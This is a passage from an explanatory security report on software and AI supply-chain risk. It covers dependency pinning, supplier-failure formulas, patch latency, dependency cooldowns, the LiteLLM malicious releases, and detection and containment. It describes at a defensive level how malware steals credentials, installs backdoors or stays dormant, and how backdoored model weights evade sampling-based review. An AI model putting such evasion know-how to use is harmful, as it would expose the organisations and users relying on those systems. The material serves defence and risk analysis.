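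Suppliers also differ in how many others depend on them. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated attacks on a network of 1.57 million npm packages. If an attacker compromised one of the 1,000 most influential packages at random, the malicious update would affect an average of 1.93% of npm's roughly 12 billion daily downloads. In the simulation, the average damage fell by 30% when the maintainers of 100 well-placed packages fixed the versions of their direct dependencies and checked each update before accepting it. When npm also let those maintainers fix the versions of indirect dependencies for everyone downstream, the damage fell by 76% with 100 packages and by 51% with only 20.

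The simulation assumes that the maintainers accept good updates without delay and catch every malicious one, which no real team could do. Still, it suggests that funding careful review at a few central packages would do more good than asking every company to review its own packages.

A company gets much less out of fixing versions when it acts alone. In a separate simulation of 20,000 projects, He and colleagues fixed the version of every direct dependency. The median number of links through which a new release could arrive automatically fell only from 65 to 60, because most dependencies were indirect. In projects with more than about 498 dependencies, the number rose, because fixed versions conflict more often and npm resolves conflicts by installing several versions of the same package, each with its own dependencies. The researchers recommend that companies instead use a lock file, which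 records the exact version of every package in the dependency graph.

Very small packages can matter as much as large ones. Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray (2026), in *Hidden Amplifiers*, look for packages with fewer than 50 methods (units of code that other code can call) and more than 50,000 dependents. One, called inherits, has 23 lines of code and about 1.19 million dependents. Of the 50 packages they examined, all deliberately chosen because they were heavily used, 12 met both conditions. Security tools usually ignore such packages until someone reports a flaw, because the code looks trivial.

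Podder and colleagues rank methods across packages by multiplying a measure of each method's complexity and importance within its package by log₁₀(dependents + 1). They tested the ranking on ten projects that had dependencies with known flaws. Of the three highest-ranked methods in each project, 43% belonged to a flawed dependency, compared with 50% when ranking by the code measure alone and 20% when ranking by dependents alone. Ten projects are too few to show which of the first two rankings is better, but the number of dependents seems to be a poor guide to where flaws are. It is more useful for predicting where attackers will go, since a package with a million dependents gives them more victims. A malicious version of inherits would harm the chatbot company no more than a malicious version of an obscure package with the same access.

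A software package often has full access to the application that uses it. Zimmermann and colleagues note that JavaScript doesn't separate the privileges of code from different packages, so a 23-line helper package can do anything the whole application can. A courier's tracking service can do much less if a company's chatbot calls it over the network with a key that only looks up parcels. When the company assesses supplier risk, it should give a lot of weight to the helper and little to the tracking service, although an ordinary vendor list would probably include only the tracking service.

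Whether the application runs a supplier's code also affects the risk, but mainly for accidental flaws. According to Podder and colleagues, developers learn to ignore warnings when they receive alerts about flaws in functions that their application never calls. Malicious code can run without the application calling it. An npm package can run a script during installation with the user's permissions, and the LiteLLM malware could run whenever Python started.

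Model files fall in between, since even a malicious one does nothing until someone loads it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Only 22.1% appeared in any public code on GitHub, and only 0.8% had served as the base for another model. A few, however, were widely used. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had switched to the safetensors format. A company that avoided the original could still pick up its unsafe file format through one of the 20 that had not. The total number of flagged models is a poor measure of this exposure, because most of them have hardly any users.

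### Fewer suppliers or more

The simplest way to reduce P is to have fewer suppliers. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* tests this with zerodep, which replaces the 39 libraries with code that uses only Python's standard library and was written with a language model's help. This removes all 88 packages and 1.46 million lines of outside code. But somebody has to maintain the replacements and fix their flaws. A company that copies the code takes on that job, and one that installs updates from zerodep has a new supplier with access to everything the 39 libraries could reach.

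Having fewer suppliers also means depending more on each one. Only a few firms supply advanced AI models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on UK financial regulation, argues that when a whole sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a shared weakness that no single firm can see or fix. For example, a bank might plan to switch to a second provider if its first one fails, but that provider may not have enough capacity if every other bank switches to it too.

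Manufacturers have argued for decades about how many suppliers to use. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Supply base complexity* (2006) recommends a moderate number, since a buyer with too few has no alternative when a factory burns down. That advice only partly applies to software, because a parts maker that fails usually just stops delivering, while a compromised software supplier can steal data while it continues to deliver.

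Adding a supplier can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on its role. Kieras, Farooq and Zhu (2020), in *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks*, represent the difference with minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. An essential component forms a group by itself, and a component with one backup forms a pair with it. If r_v is the chance that component v fails and W is the list of groups w, the system's risk is

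R = 1 − ∏_{w∈W} (1 − ∏_{v∈w} r_v).

Suppose the chatbot needs an inference engine, a base image and a gateway, each with a 1% chance of failing. R is then 3.0%. If the company adds a second gateway that can take over from the first, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, and R falls to 2.0%. If it instead adds a fourth component that the chatbot can't work without, R rises to 3.9%.

The second gateway protects against an outage, because customers lose service only if both gateways fail. But if both hold the company's keys, the second gateway raises the risk of theft to 3.9%, because a thief needs to compromise only one of them. The company can avoid most of this added risk by giving the backup gateway no keys until it needs them.

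A backup helps only as far as it fails independently. If both gateways use the same compromised library, they may fail together, and the chance of losing both could be close to 1% instead of 0.01%. Kieras and colleagues conclude from their case studies that missing components or links are a bigger problem for such models than inaccurate probabilities. A company with limited time should therefore find out what its two gateways share before refining its guess of 1%.

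Berger, Gerstenfeld and Zeng (2004), in *How many suppliers are best?*, distinguish "super-events", which affect many or all suppliers, from "unique events", which affect only one. If a super-event that stops every supplier has chance s, and each supplier otherwise fails with chance u, the chance of losing all n interchangeable suppliers is

s + (1 − s)uⁿ.

With s at 0.5% and u at 5%, the risk that all suppliers fail at once is 5.5% with one supplier, 0.75% with two and 0.51% with three. The second supplier removes most of the risk, the third removes little, and no number of suppliers can bring it below 0.5%. A later model, in *The optimal number of suppliers considering the costs of individual supplier failures* (2007), adds the partial loss when one supplier fails and the others keep going. That loss makes a long list of backups less attractive, since each extra supplier is one more that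 can fail.

The best dependencies for the chatbot company to remove are small packages that run with full privileges and do something its own developers could write in an afternoon. A second supplier is worth paying for where an outage would stop the business, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

### Do companies with more suppliers have more breaches?

The formula predicts that they should, other things being equal. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of this among the studies here, in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*. They studied 38,345 companies in health care, oil and gas, and retail, about 3.3% of which had a recorded breach over three years. They trained three models to predict breaches and scored each by how often it ranked a company that had a breach as more likely to be breached than one that didn't. Guessing would score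 50%.

A model given only a company's sector and number of employees scored 76.5%. Adding ratings of the company's own security raised the score to 77.8%, and adding information about its suppliers raised it to 78.8%. The paper's abstract attributes a gain of 2.3 points to the supplier information, but 1.3 of those points came from adding the company's own security ratings. The remaining point can't be attributed to the number of suppliers alone, because the supplier information also included the suppliers' security ratings and past breaches. Companies that bought more digital products, weighted by how risky each type was, did tend to have more breaches.

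This doesn't show that the suppliers caused the breaches. Large companies have more suppliers, but also more staff to deceive and more data worth stealing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of suppliers may simply indicate complicated IT, which is harder to defend against any attack. Hospitals are legally required to report breaches, so more of theirs become public. The researchers mapped suppliers partly from internet records and website links, which probably reveal more about companies with a large online presence.

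Careless management could also explain some of the pattern. *Risky Business* (2019) finds that weaknesses visible from outside an organisation correlate with security incidents, and suggests that both come from "security immaturity". An immature company might sign up vendors without checking them and also leave its own servers unpatched. It would then have many suppliers and many breaches even if no attacker reached it through a supplier.

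Breach datasets also differ in how they count a breach at a supplier, and each method can mislead. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) describes a breach at Sabre, a travel technology company, that one widely used dataset records as a single event under Sabre's name. The datasets of US state attorneys general instead record such a breach as a series of events at the affected client firms. The first method hides the effect of having suppliers, because the clients seem to have had no breach, while the second can make one compromise look like many separate failures.

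In npm, Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages a package trusts and the number of known vulnerabilities affecting it. Part of this correlation is true by definition, because a vulnerability in a dependency counts against every package that uses it. They also counted vulnerabilities rather than attacks. A better test would follow similar companies as they add or drop suppliers and record how each attacker got in. Hu and colleagues ask for breach records that separate attacks through suppliers from attacks on a company's own systems, which would make such a test possible.

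## How patch speed changes the risk

A supplier can harm its customers without being compromised, by accidentally shipping a flaw. Once somebody publishes the flaw, attackers can read about it as easily as customers can. A customer's risk then depends largely on its patch latency, the time between when the flaw or its fix is published and when the customer installs the fix.

### The exposure formula

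Suppose attackers use a published flaw against the chatbot company at an average rate of λ successful attacks a day, and the company installs the fix after T days. The formula for many suppliers carries over, with short stretches of time in place of suppliers and λT in place of the sum of their risks. The chance of at least one successful attack before the fix is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−λT).

At an illustrative rate of 5% a day, the chance of compromise is 4.9% if the company patches after one day, 29.5% after seven days and 77.7% after 30.

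The first days of delay in patching add the most risk. Cutting a week from a 30-day latency lowers the risk by about nine percentage points, while cutting a week from an eight-day latency lowers it by 28 points. A slow company gains little from patching slightly sooner, because an attack has probably already happened by then.

Days of exposure also add up across flaws. If attackers were using ten flaws a year against the company and it left each open for a week, its risk would be 97%, the same as from one flaw left open for 70 days. But attackers ignore most flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), reports 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every hundred published in the first half of 2026. For most flaws λ is therefore close to zero, but the company rarely knows in advance which ones.

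### Why the attack rate is not constant

A constant λ means that a flaw is as likely to be attacked on its hundredth day as on its first. Real attacks cluster at the start and then continue for years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the delay between publication and the first known attack for 495 flaws added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median delay was 80 days. The table compares these delays with those expected from a constant rate with the same median.

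| Time since publication | Attacked by then, at a constant rate | Attacked by then, in VulnCheck's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9% | 23.4% |
| 31 days | 23.6% | 38.6% |
| 1 year | 95.8% | 70.1% |

Almost a quarter of the flaws were under attack by the day of publication, and 30% were first attacked more than a year later. A company could replace λT in the formula with the sum of separate daily rates, but VulnCheck's figures don't supply those rates. They record the first attack anywhere in the world, not the chance that a particular company is hit.

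Attackers also often start before a patch is available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began an average of a week before the patch's release. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2026 estimate is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 80 days because Google measures from the patch's release rather than the flaw's publication, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower a mean.

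Fast patching can't remove attackers' head start. If attackers have been able to exploit a flaw for seven days when the fix appears, a company that installs the fix a day later has been exposed for eight days. At a rate of 5% a day, its risk of compromise is 33%, compared with 4.9% for a single day of exposure.

### How long patching takes

Most organisations take far longer than a day. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. By the illustrative formula, that increase raises the risk from 80% to 88%. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier.

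Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's study, gives a median of nine days, but its figure measures something different from Verizon's. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately, starting when a scan detects it. If a company patches 90 of its 100 vulnerable machines within nine days and the rest in six weeks, its median by this count is nine days or less, even though it took six weeks to patch the flaw fully. An attacker needs only one of the ten remaining machines, so Verizon's figure is the better guide to exposure.

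Abbasi attributes the slower progress to volume. The median stayed at nine days in 2025, but cases involving known exploited flaws had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can keep up. Qualys sells such automation and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the backlog is real. Garrity notes that CISA now asks for fixes in as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous. If the risk is 5% a day, even a three-day wait would carry a 14% risk.

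Software projects that depend on open-source packages can be slower still. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects in Maven, the main registry for Java packages, took to adopt security fixes after their release. Many projects use Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, which proposes new versions for a developer to accept. The median delay was 110.6 days for projects that showed no sign of using the bot, 73.2 days where it proposed only security updates, and 10.4 days where it proposed every new version.

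The difference between the last two comes mostly from when the bot acts. It waits for somebody to publish an advisory, the formal notice of a flaw, before making a security update, but acts on a version update as soon as a new release appears. Projects that ask for every new version may also be better maintained in other ways, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Even among those projects, 31% of fixes arrived more than 90 days late.

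### Fast updates also deliver malicious releases

Checking for updates more often brings in fixes sooner, but it also brings in malicious releases sooner because the update bot can't tell them apart. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 56% of the update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily and that other tools automatically merged about 8% of the bot's proposals. When a project uses both daily updates and automatic merging, a malicious release can enter it within a day, before anyone reviews it.

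On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for making web requests, and published two malicious versions. Researchers discovered them about three hours later, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*. A customer who waited half a day before installing new versions would have avoided them.

Under a waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, the installer ignores any release that has been public for less than a set time. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the best data on how long to wait. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. None with a known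 removal time stayed up for more than two and a half days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

The wait has to be strict to have this effect. Since version 11, pnpm, an npm-compatible installer, has applied a one-day wait by default, but it installs the new version anyway if no older one satisfies the request. In recent versions of pnpm, this exception doesn't apply when the user sets the wait explicitly.

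These results probably overstate the benefit of waiting periods, because the sample contains only attacks that somebody discovered and documented. It also leaves out attackers who spend months gaining a project's trust. In 2024, one such attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. The malicious versions were public for about five weeks before anyone noticed, so a seven-day wait would not have kept them out.

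If everybody waits before installing new releases, malware in them may take longer to find. Researchers discovered the malware in the March LiteLLM release because it crashed a machine that had installed it, and they might have found it a week later if nobody had installed it for a week. William Woodruff, a security engineer whose case for a seven-day wait LWN summarises, argues that security vendors and other researchers usually detect an attack within a week once the attacker starts using it. Vendors that scan every new release don't depend on victims, so a wait would still give them time to find malware. But Datadog Security Labs warns that attackers may respond to longer waits by making their malware lie dormant until the wait is over. Scanners could still catch such malware, but it would give no early sign on the machines that installed it.

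### Choosing a waiting period

A longer wait catches more malicious releases and leaves known flaws open for longer. Let a be the number of malicious releases a year that would reach a company if it installed everything at once, and b the number of flaws a year that attackers would use against it. Let S(w) be the share of malicious releases that nobody has discovered after w days. If the company installs each update as soon as the wait of w days ends, the expected number of compromises a year is roughly

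R(w) = a·S(w) + b·(1 − e^(−λw)).

As w grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Suppose that a and b are both 0.2, or one every five years, and that λ is again 5% a day. Based on Santos-Grueiro's releases, S(w) is roughly 5 in 41 after one day and 1 in 41 after seven. The table shows the expected compromises a year among 100 such companies, on the cautious assumption that the 41st release is never found.

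| Waiting period | From malicious releases | From open flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 day | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 7 days | 0.5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 30 days | 0.5 | 15.5 | 16.0 |

On these numbers, a one-day wait is the best of the four. The result depends on the ratio of a to b, which nobody knows well. Seven days becomes better than one if malicious releases are more than about 2.5 times as common as flaws that attackers use. The first row is also too pessimistic, since a company that updates once a week would usually miss a release that was online for three hours. A different λ would change the totals, but in general the first day of waiting removes most of the danger from malicious releases, and each later day removes less while the known flaws stay open.

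Two events at LiteLLM in 2026 show the dangers of installing updates too quickly and too slowly. The malicious release of October was available for less than three hours, so users who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. They would have had to apply the wait to container images too, since a setting in the Python installer doesn't cover them. In April, attackers began using a flaw in the gateway about 36 hours after its advisory entered the vulnerability feeds, the databases that security tools check for new flaws. A seven-day wait would have left the flaw unpatched when the attacks started. If the fix and the advisory came out together, a one-day wait would have left about 12 hours to install the fix, enough for a company with automatic updates but not for one that schedules them for the weekend.

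### Exempting urgent fixes

A company can avoid much of this conflict by applying the wait to ordinary updates, where a week's delay does little harm, and lifting it for releases that fix a known flaw. In the table, a seven-day wait with a perfect exemption would leave only the 0.5 compromises from malicious releases.

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its waiting period for updates within ten months of the feature's launch in July 2025. Of the 92 with a known motive, 83 adopted it for security, often prompted by a warning from an automatic checking tool. None of the 135 had dropped the feature entirely. Nearly all set one general delay rather than different delays for different updates, and 64% of these general delays were seven days.

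Dependabot also allows separate delays for major, minor and patch versions, but fewer than one in ten used each setting. These settings wouldn't have helped much here, because a security fix usually comes as a patch version and an attacker can give a malicious release the same kind of number.

An advisory is a better signal for when to skip the wait. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes how Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version carries an advisory or its maintainers have withdrawn it. The company then stays on an old version only while nobody has reported anything wrong with it. But a fix that comes out a week before its advisory gets no exemption during that week, and a false advisory could hurry a malicious release past the wait. Someone should therefore review exempted releases before they go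 into production, which is feasible because there are far fewer of them than releases overall.

Exemptions also need to be narrow. Santos-Grueiro studied a related control in pnpm, an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix for an older version line by hand, without provenance. Under the policy, pnpm refuses this genuine fix as a possible takeover. At least 994 public repositories have listed that exact version as an exception, which is sound, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages. A company that exempted all of axios to install the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let in version 0.30.4, which the attacker published.

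### AI-assisted discovery and the PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the day of LiteLLM's malicious release, the maintainers of PHP shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. A company that installed every update immediately would have received both the PHP fixes and the LiteLLM malware. If it had waited a day before installing any update, it would have avoided the malware but left its website exposed to the PHP flaws. Only a waiting rule that exempted urgent fixes would have kept out the malware and let the PHP fixes through.

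AI-assisted discovery shortens the time available to patch a flaw because attackers can use similar tools. Once they know roughly where a flaw is, a model can help them find it and write an attack. In the PHP case, word leaked before the fixes were ready, so attackers had a chance to start looking while customers had nothing to install. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

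Mass exploitation had not followed by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). By then, attacks had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But working attacks existed within five days of the fix, when a company with a seven-day wait for updates and no exemptions would still have been vulnerable.

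The broader figures for early 2026 are less alarming than the PHP episode. Garrity found 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. So far, AI seems to have given defenders many more flaws to fix without a matching increase in attacks. Defenders still lose time, because the few flaws that matter are harder to pick out of a longer list. Garrity's data end in June 2026, and attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication, so the count of 14 will probably rise.

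Attackers also target AI products. Garrity lists 28 exploited flaws in software for building models, routing requests and running agents, the kinds of components the chatbot company uses. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get in and search for credentials, probably including keys to AI services.

### When the supplier is slow to patch

The chatbot company controls how quickly it patches software it runs itself, but the supplier patches a hosted service, and every customer is exposed until it finishes. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates what this could mean for banks that share AI suppliers. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. A program generated all of the simulation's data, including the vendors, the banks and the links between them, and Leytes warns against reading any result as a forecast.

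The simulated system has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, joined by 2,476 service links, along with 1,400 loans and other exposures between banks. It runs in daily steps:

1. A compromised vendor infects each other vendor that shares a bank with it, with a chance of 10% per step.
2. A compromised vendor recovers with a chance of 18% per step, which represents patching, and is then immune. On average this takes five and a half steps.
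3. While a vendor is compromised, each bank that uses it may become impaired. The chance grows with the bank's reliance on that vendor and on AI in general.
4. A badly impaired bank passes losses on to the banks it trades with, and a bank that takes too large a loss defaults.

| Starting point | Impaired banks at the peak, on average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minor vendors at once | About 27 | Almost none |
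| One top vendor | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| One top vendor, with patching at half speed | 152 | $2.3 trillion |
| Two top vendors at once | 187 | $3.0 trillion |

Halving the speed of patching raises the number of impaired banks by 19% and the loss by 45%. Leytes argues that impairment should grow in proportion to patch latency, so the number of impaired banks should double. The number can't double here because more than half of the 220 banks are already impaired at normal speed.

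Leytes's own mathematics also suggests that patching alone could not stop the spread. The expected number of vendors that one compromised vendor infects at the start is

R₀ = αk/γ,

where α is the infection rate (0.10), k the average number of vendors that share a bank with it (about 41) and γ the recovery rate (0.18). This gives about 23. An outbreak dies out reliably only if R₀ is below 1. Even if every vendor recovered in a single step, R₀ would be 4.1. In this model, patching faster reduces the damage, but stopping the outbreak would require making it much harder for a compromise to move from one vendor to another.

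That conclusion depends on the first rule, which is doubtful. An attacker can't move between two vendors just because they share a customer. Leytes accepts that real attackers would need something like shared code or login systems.

Leytes compares a compromise of ten minor vendors with a compromise of the top vendor, and concludes that the concentration of vendors matters more than their number. But the model was built with one vendor serving 194 of the 220 banks, so it could hardly have shown anything else about a compromise of that vendor. The figure for the minor vendors is also hard to reconcile with the stated rules. Almost any minor vendor would share a bank with the largest one, and would have about a 38% chance of infecting it before recovering. With ten of them compromised, the largest vendor would nearly always be infected too, and the outcome should look much like the second row.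 Perhaps the code contains a limit that the paper doesn't describe. A shared supplier may well be more dangerous than several obscure ones for other reasons, but this simulation adds little evidence for that.

### Why models are harder to patch than packages

If a Python package has a flaw, its maintainer publishes a corrected version, an advisory lists the affected versions, and tools such as Dependabot or pip-audit alert the projects that use them. Each project then installs the new version. In an October 2026 study of flagged models on Hugging Face, Nguyen and colleagues found that most of these steps have no equivalent for models.

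First, developers get no alert when their programs download a flagged model by name, even though the warnings about these models are public. The researchers found references to flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. They also found 185 software packages, mostly container images, from repositories that referred to flagged models. A company could install one of these packages without knowing that it involved a model.

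Correcting a model also doesn't correct its derivatives. When a maintainer fixes a library, the applications that depend on it can fetch the fixed version the next time they install their packages. A fine-tuned model, however, is a separate set of weights, so replacing the original later doesn't change it. The flagged models had 419 known fine-tuned derivatives, 100 of them made directly from a single image-recognition model, Ultralytics' YOLO11. Each derivative's owner has to update it, and many owners have moved on to other projects. This helps explain why most derivatives of the widely used sentiment classifier kept its unsafe format.

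If the danger is a file format that can run code, the owner can convert the weights to another format without changing the model's behaviour. Scanners flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives, but they had not examined most of the classifier's derivatives, so the true number may be higher. A backdoor in the weights takes more than three days to fix, because converting the file leaves it in place. The developer has to retrain the original or try to remove the backdoor, and the owner of each derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version. Users then have to test the new model, because its answers may differ, and rebuild any adapters or search indexes made for the old one.

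In the meantime, a user can often block the dangerous behaviour when loading the model, but few do. Nguyen and colleagues examined code that loaded flagged models through common AI libraries and found 533 places where a program could run code hidden in a model file. In 261 of these, the library offered a safeguard, such as an option to accept only safetensors files, but the developer had left it out or switched it off. In the other 272, the function that the developer called had no safeguard. The researchers didn't run the programs, so some of these places may be harmless in practice. Users can fix the 261 with a small change to their own code, without waiting for the model's owner to act.

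## Detecting and containing a compromise

Some malicious releases will get past a waiting period and every other preventive control. The chatbot company therefore needs ways to detect a compromised component and to limit what it can do before and after detection.

### Scanning new releases

The first chance to catch a malicious package is at the registry. Automatic scanners check new uploads for warning signs, such as scrambled code, commands that run during installation, or code that searches a disk for passwords. People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and PyPI depends on outside researchers to scan many of them. Reports from researchers it trusts carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. Nobody can install a quarantined project, but an administrator can restore it if the reports were wrong, so PyPI can act before it is certain that a project is malicious.

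Scanners have trouble with packages such as LiteLLM, whose normal work resembles theft because it involves reading cloud keys and sending data to many outside services. They also can't examine code that an attacker hasn't delivered yet. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the March malware contacted the attackers' server every 50 minutes to find out where to download a further program. The server returned only a placeholder, which the attackers could replace with a real program at any time.

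### Signing logs and source code

Maintainers can set an alert for new entries under their project's name in Sigstore's public log. The alert can expose a thief who signs from an unfamiliar workflow or on a day when no release was planned. It can't reveal an unsigned upload. The March attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process, so the log would have had no entry from them.

In October the malicious release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, so a log entry for it would have named the expected publisher. Only someone who knew the release schedule could have found it suspicious, and LiteLLM was releasing more often than usual that week. In such a case, a public log is more useful for investigating a compromise than for detecting it. According to The Hacker News, the attacker deleted the pipeline's records about 15 minutes after publication, but could not have deleted entries from a public log.

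Another check compares the published package with the project's public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that LiteLLM's source on GitHub stayed clean throughout the March attack, so an audit of the source alone would have found nothing. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the October release with the public code file by file. The release's source archive matched a version of the public code from that morning, apart from five edited files. One edit added a line to the build settings that made the build tool copy in a folder containing the malware. The public code doesn't contain this folder, and the attacker had left it out of the source archive, so the added line was the archive's only trace of it.

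The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate LiteLLM releases. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged those releases too, and people would soon have started ignoring its alerts. Comparison also misses malicious code that an attacker gets into the public source itself. Compiled files are harder to check because the tester has to rebuild them first, and model weights can't be checked by rebuilding at all because of the verifiability gap.

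### Network traffic and model behaviour

A company can monitor what a component does once it is running. A gateway normally contacts only a few addresses, such as those of its model providers and its database, so a connection to any other address should trigger an alert. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person skimming a log might miss the difference, but software that checks each address against a fixed list would flag it.

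Singh found that the October malware also installed a backdoor, which read a server address from a file on GitHub every hour. Developers' laptops contact GitHub all day, so these requests would look normal from a laptop, though not from a production gateway. Network alerts also tend to come late, because a program can send out a few passwords in less than a second.

To monitor the model itself, the company can ask it the same test questions every day and compare the answers, review a sample of real conversations, and record each tool call. The daily questions may reveal that a supplier has changed a rented model, but daily questions and sampling are both poor ways to find a backdoor. Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, a backdoor's trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000, and staff review 1% of conversations. The backdoor would activate about once every 100 days, and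 a reviewer would see it about once every 27 years.

Checking tool calls is more promising, because software can check all of them. If the chatbot should look up orders only for the customer it is talking to, a simple rule can block every other lookup, whatever prompted it. A backdoor that changes only the wording of an answer would still get through.

### How long detection takes

PyPI measured how long the malicious packages stayed available in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM and in another early 2026 attack on telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. The October rows below are calculated from times that LiteLLM and The Hacker News published.

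| Malicious release | Upload to first report | First report to removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx on PyPI | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 27 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 44 min |
| LiteLLM container images, October | 20 min | 2 h 14 min | 2 h 34 min |

Removal took longer than discovery in three of the four cases. In October, about three-quarters of the exposure on PyPI came after a researcher had reported the attack. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, but this was no faster than the response to LiteLLM.

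PyPI (2025) gives broader figures for that year, when it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within 24. These times are measured from the report, so they exclude the period before anyone noticed the malware. Responses are still far faster than a few years ago. PyPI (2024) describes the time that malware stayed online as falling from months and days to hours and minutes, although one report that year went unhandled for about 6,000 minutes, or more than four days, over a holiday weekend.

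AI assistants can shorten the time between suspecting a compromise and reporting it. Callum McMahon, who reported the March LiteLLM malware, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that a fresh download, opened in an isolated container, was malicious. Claude also suggested which PyPI address to write to. Willison (2026) links to McMahon's transcripts.

All these times measure how quickly people found a bad package, so they leave out the earlier stages of an attack. The October attacker took the LiteLLM owner's token eleven days before publishing anything, and nobody noticed. Comparable detection times for tampered models don't seem to exist.

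### Why no detector can be perfect

In the 1984 paper *Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that can copy itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs.

Suppose there were a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and always answers correctly. Someone could then write a program V that contains a copy of D, runs it on V's own code, and does the opposite of what D predicts:

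- If D(V) = "virus", V does nothing.
- If D(V) = "harmless", V infects other programs.

No virus detector D can be right about a program V that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D calls V a virus, V never infects anything, and if D calls V harmless, V spreads. A perfect virus detector therefore can't exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of self-reference in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same reasoning rules out a perfect detector of password thieves if V steals passwords instead of infecting programs.

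The proof only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, so many useful detectors are still possible. A scanner could be right about almost all the programs people write. A scanner could also answer "unsure" and reject every program it can't show to be harmless. It would then miss no harmful programs, but it would reject some good ones. Safetensors avoids the problem because its weight files contain no instructions to run. A network monitor reacts to what a program has just done, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

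An attacker can still test malware against the available scanners and change it until none of them flags it. Cohen's theorem means that no version of a scanner will permanently prevent this, but a company can't use the theorem to work out how often its scanner will be wrong.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 artefacts, one of which is malicious. It has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of malicious artefacts, and it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average it produces 0.95 true alerts and 99.99 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

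0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the scanner judges 99% of artefacts correctly. Raising the sensitivity to 100% increases the share of alerts that are real to only 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% increases it to 49%.

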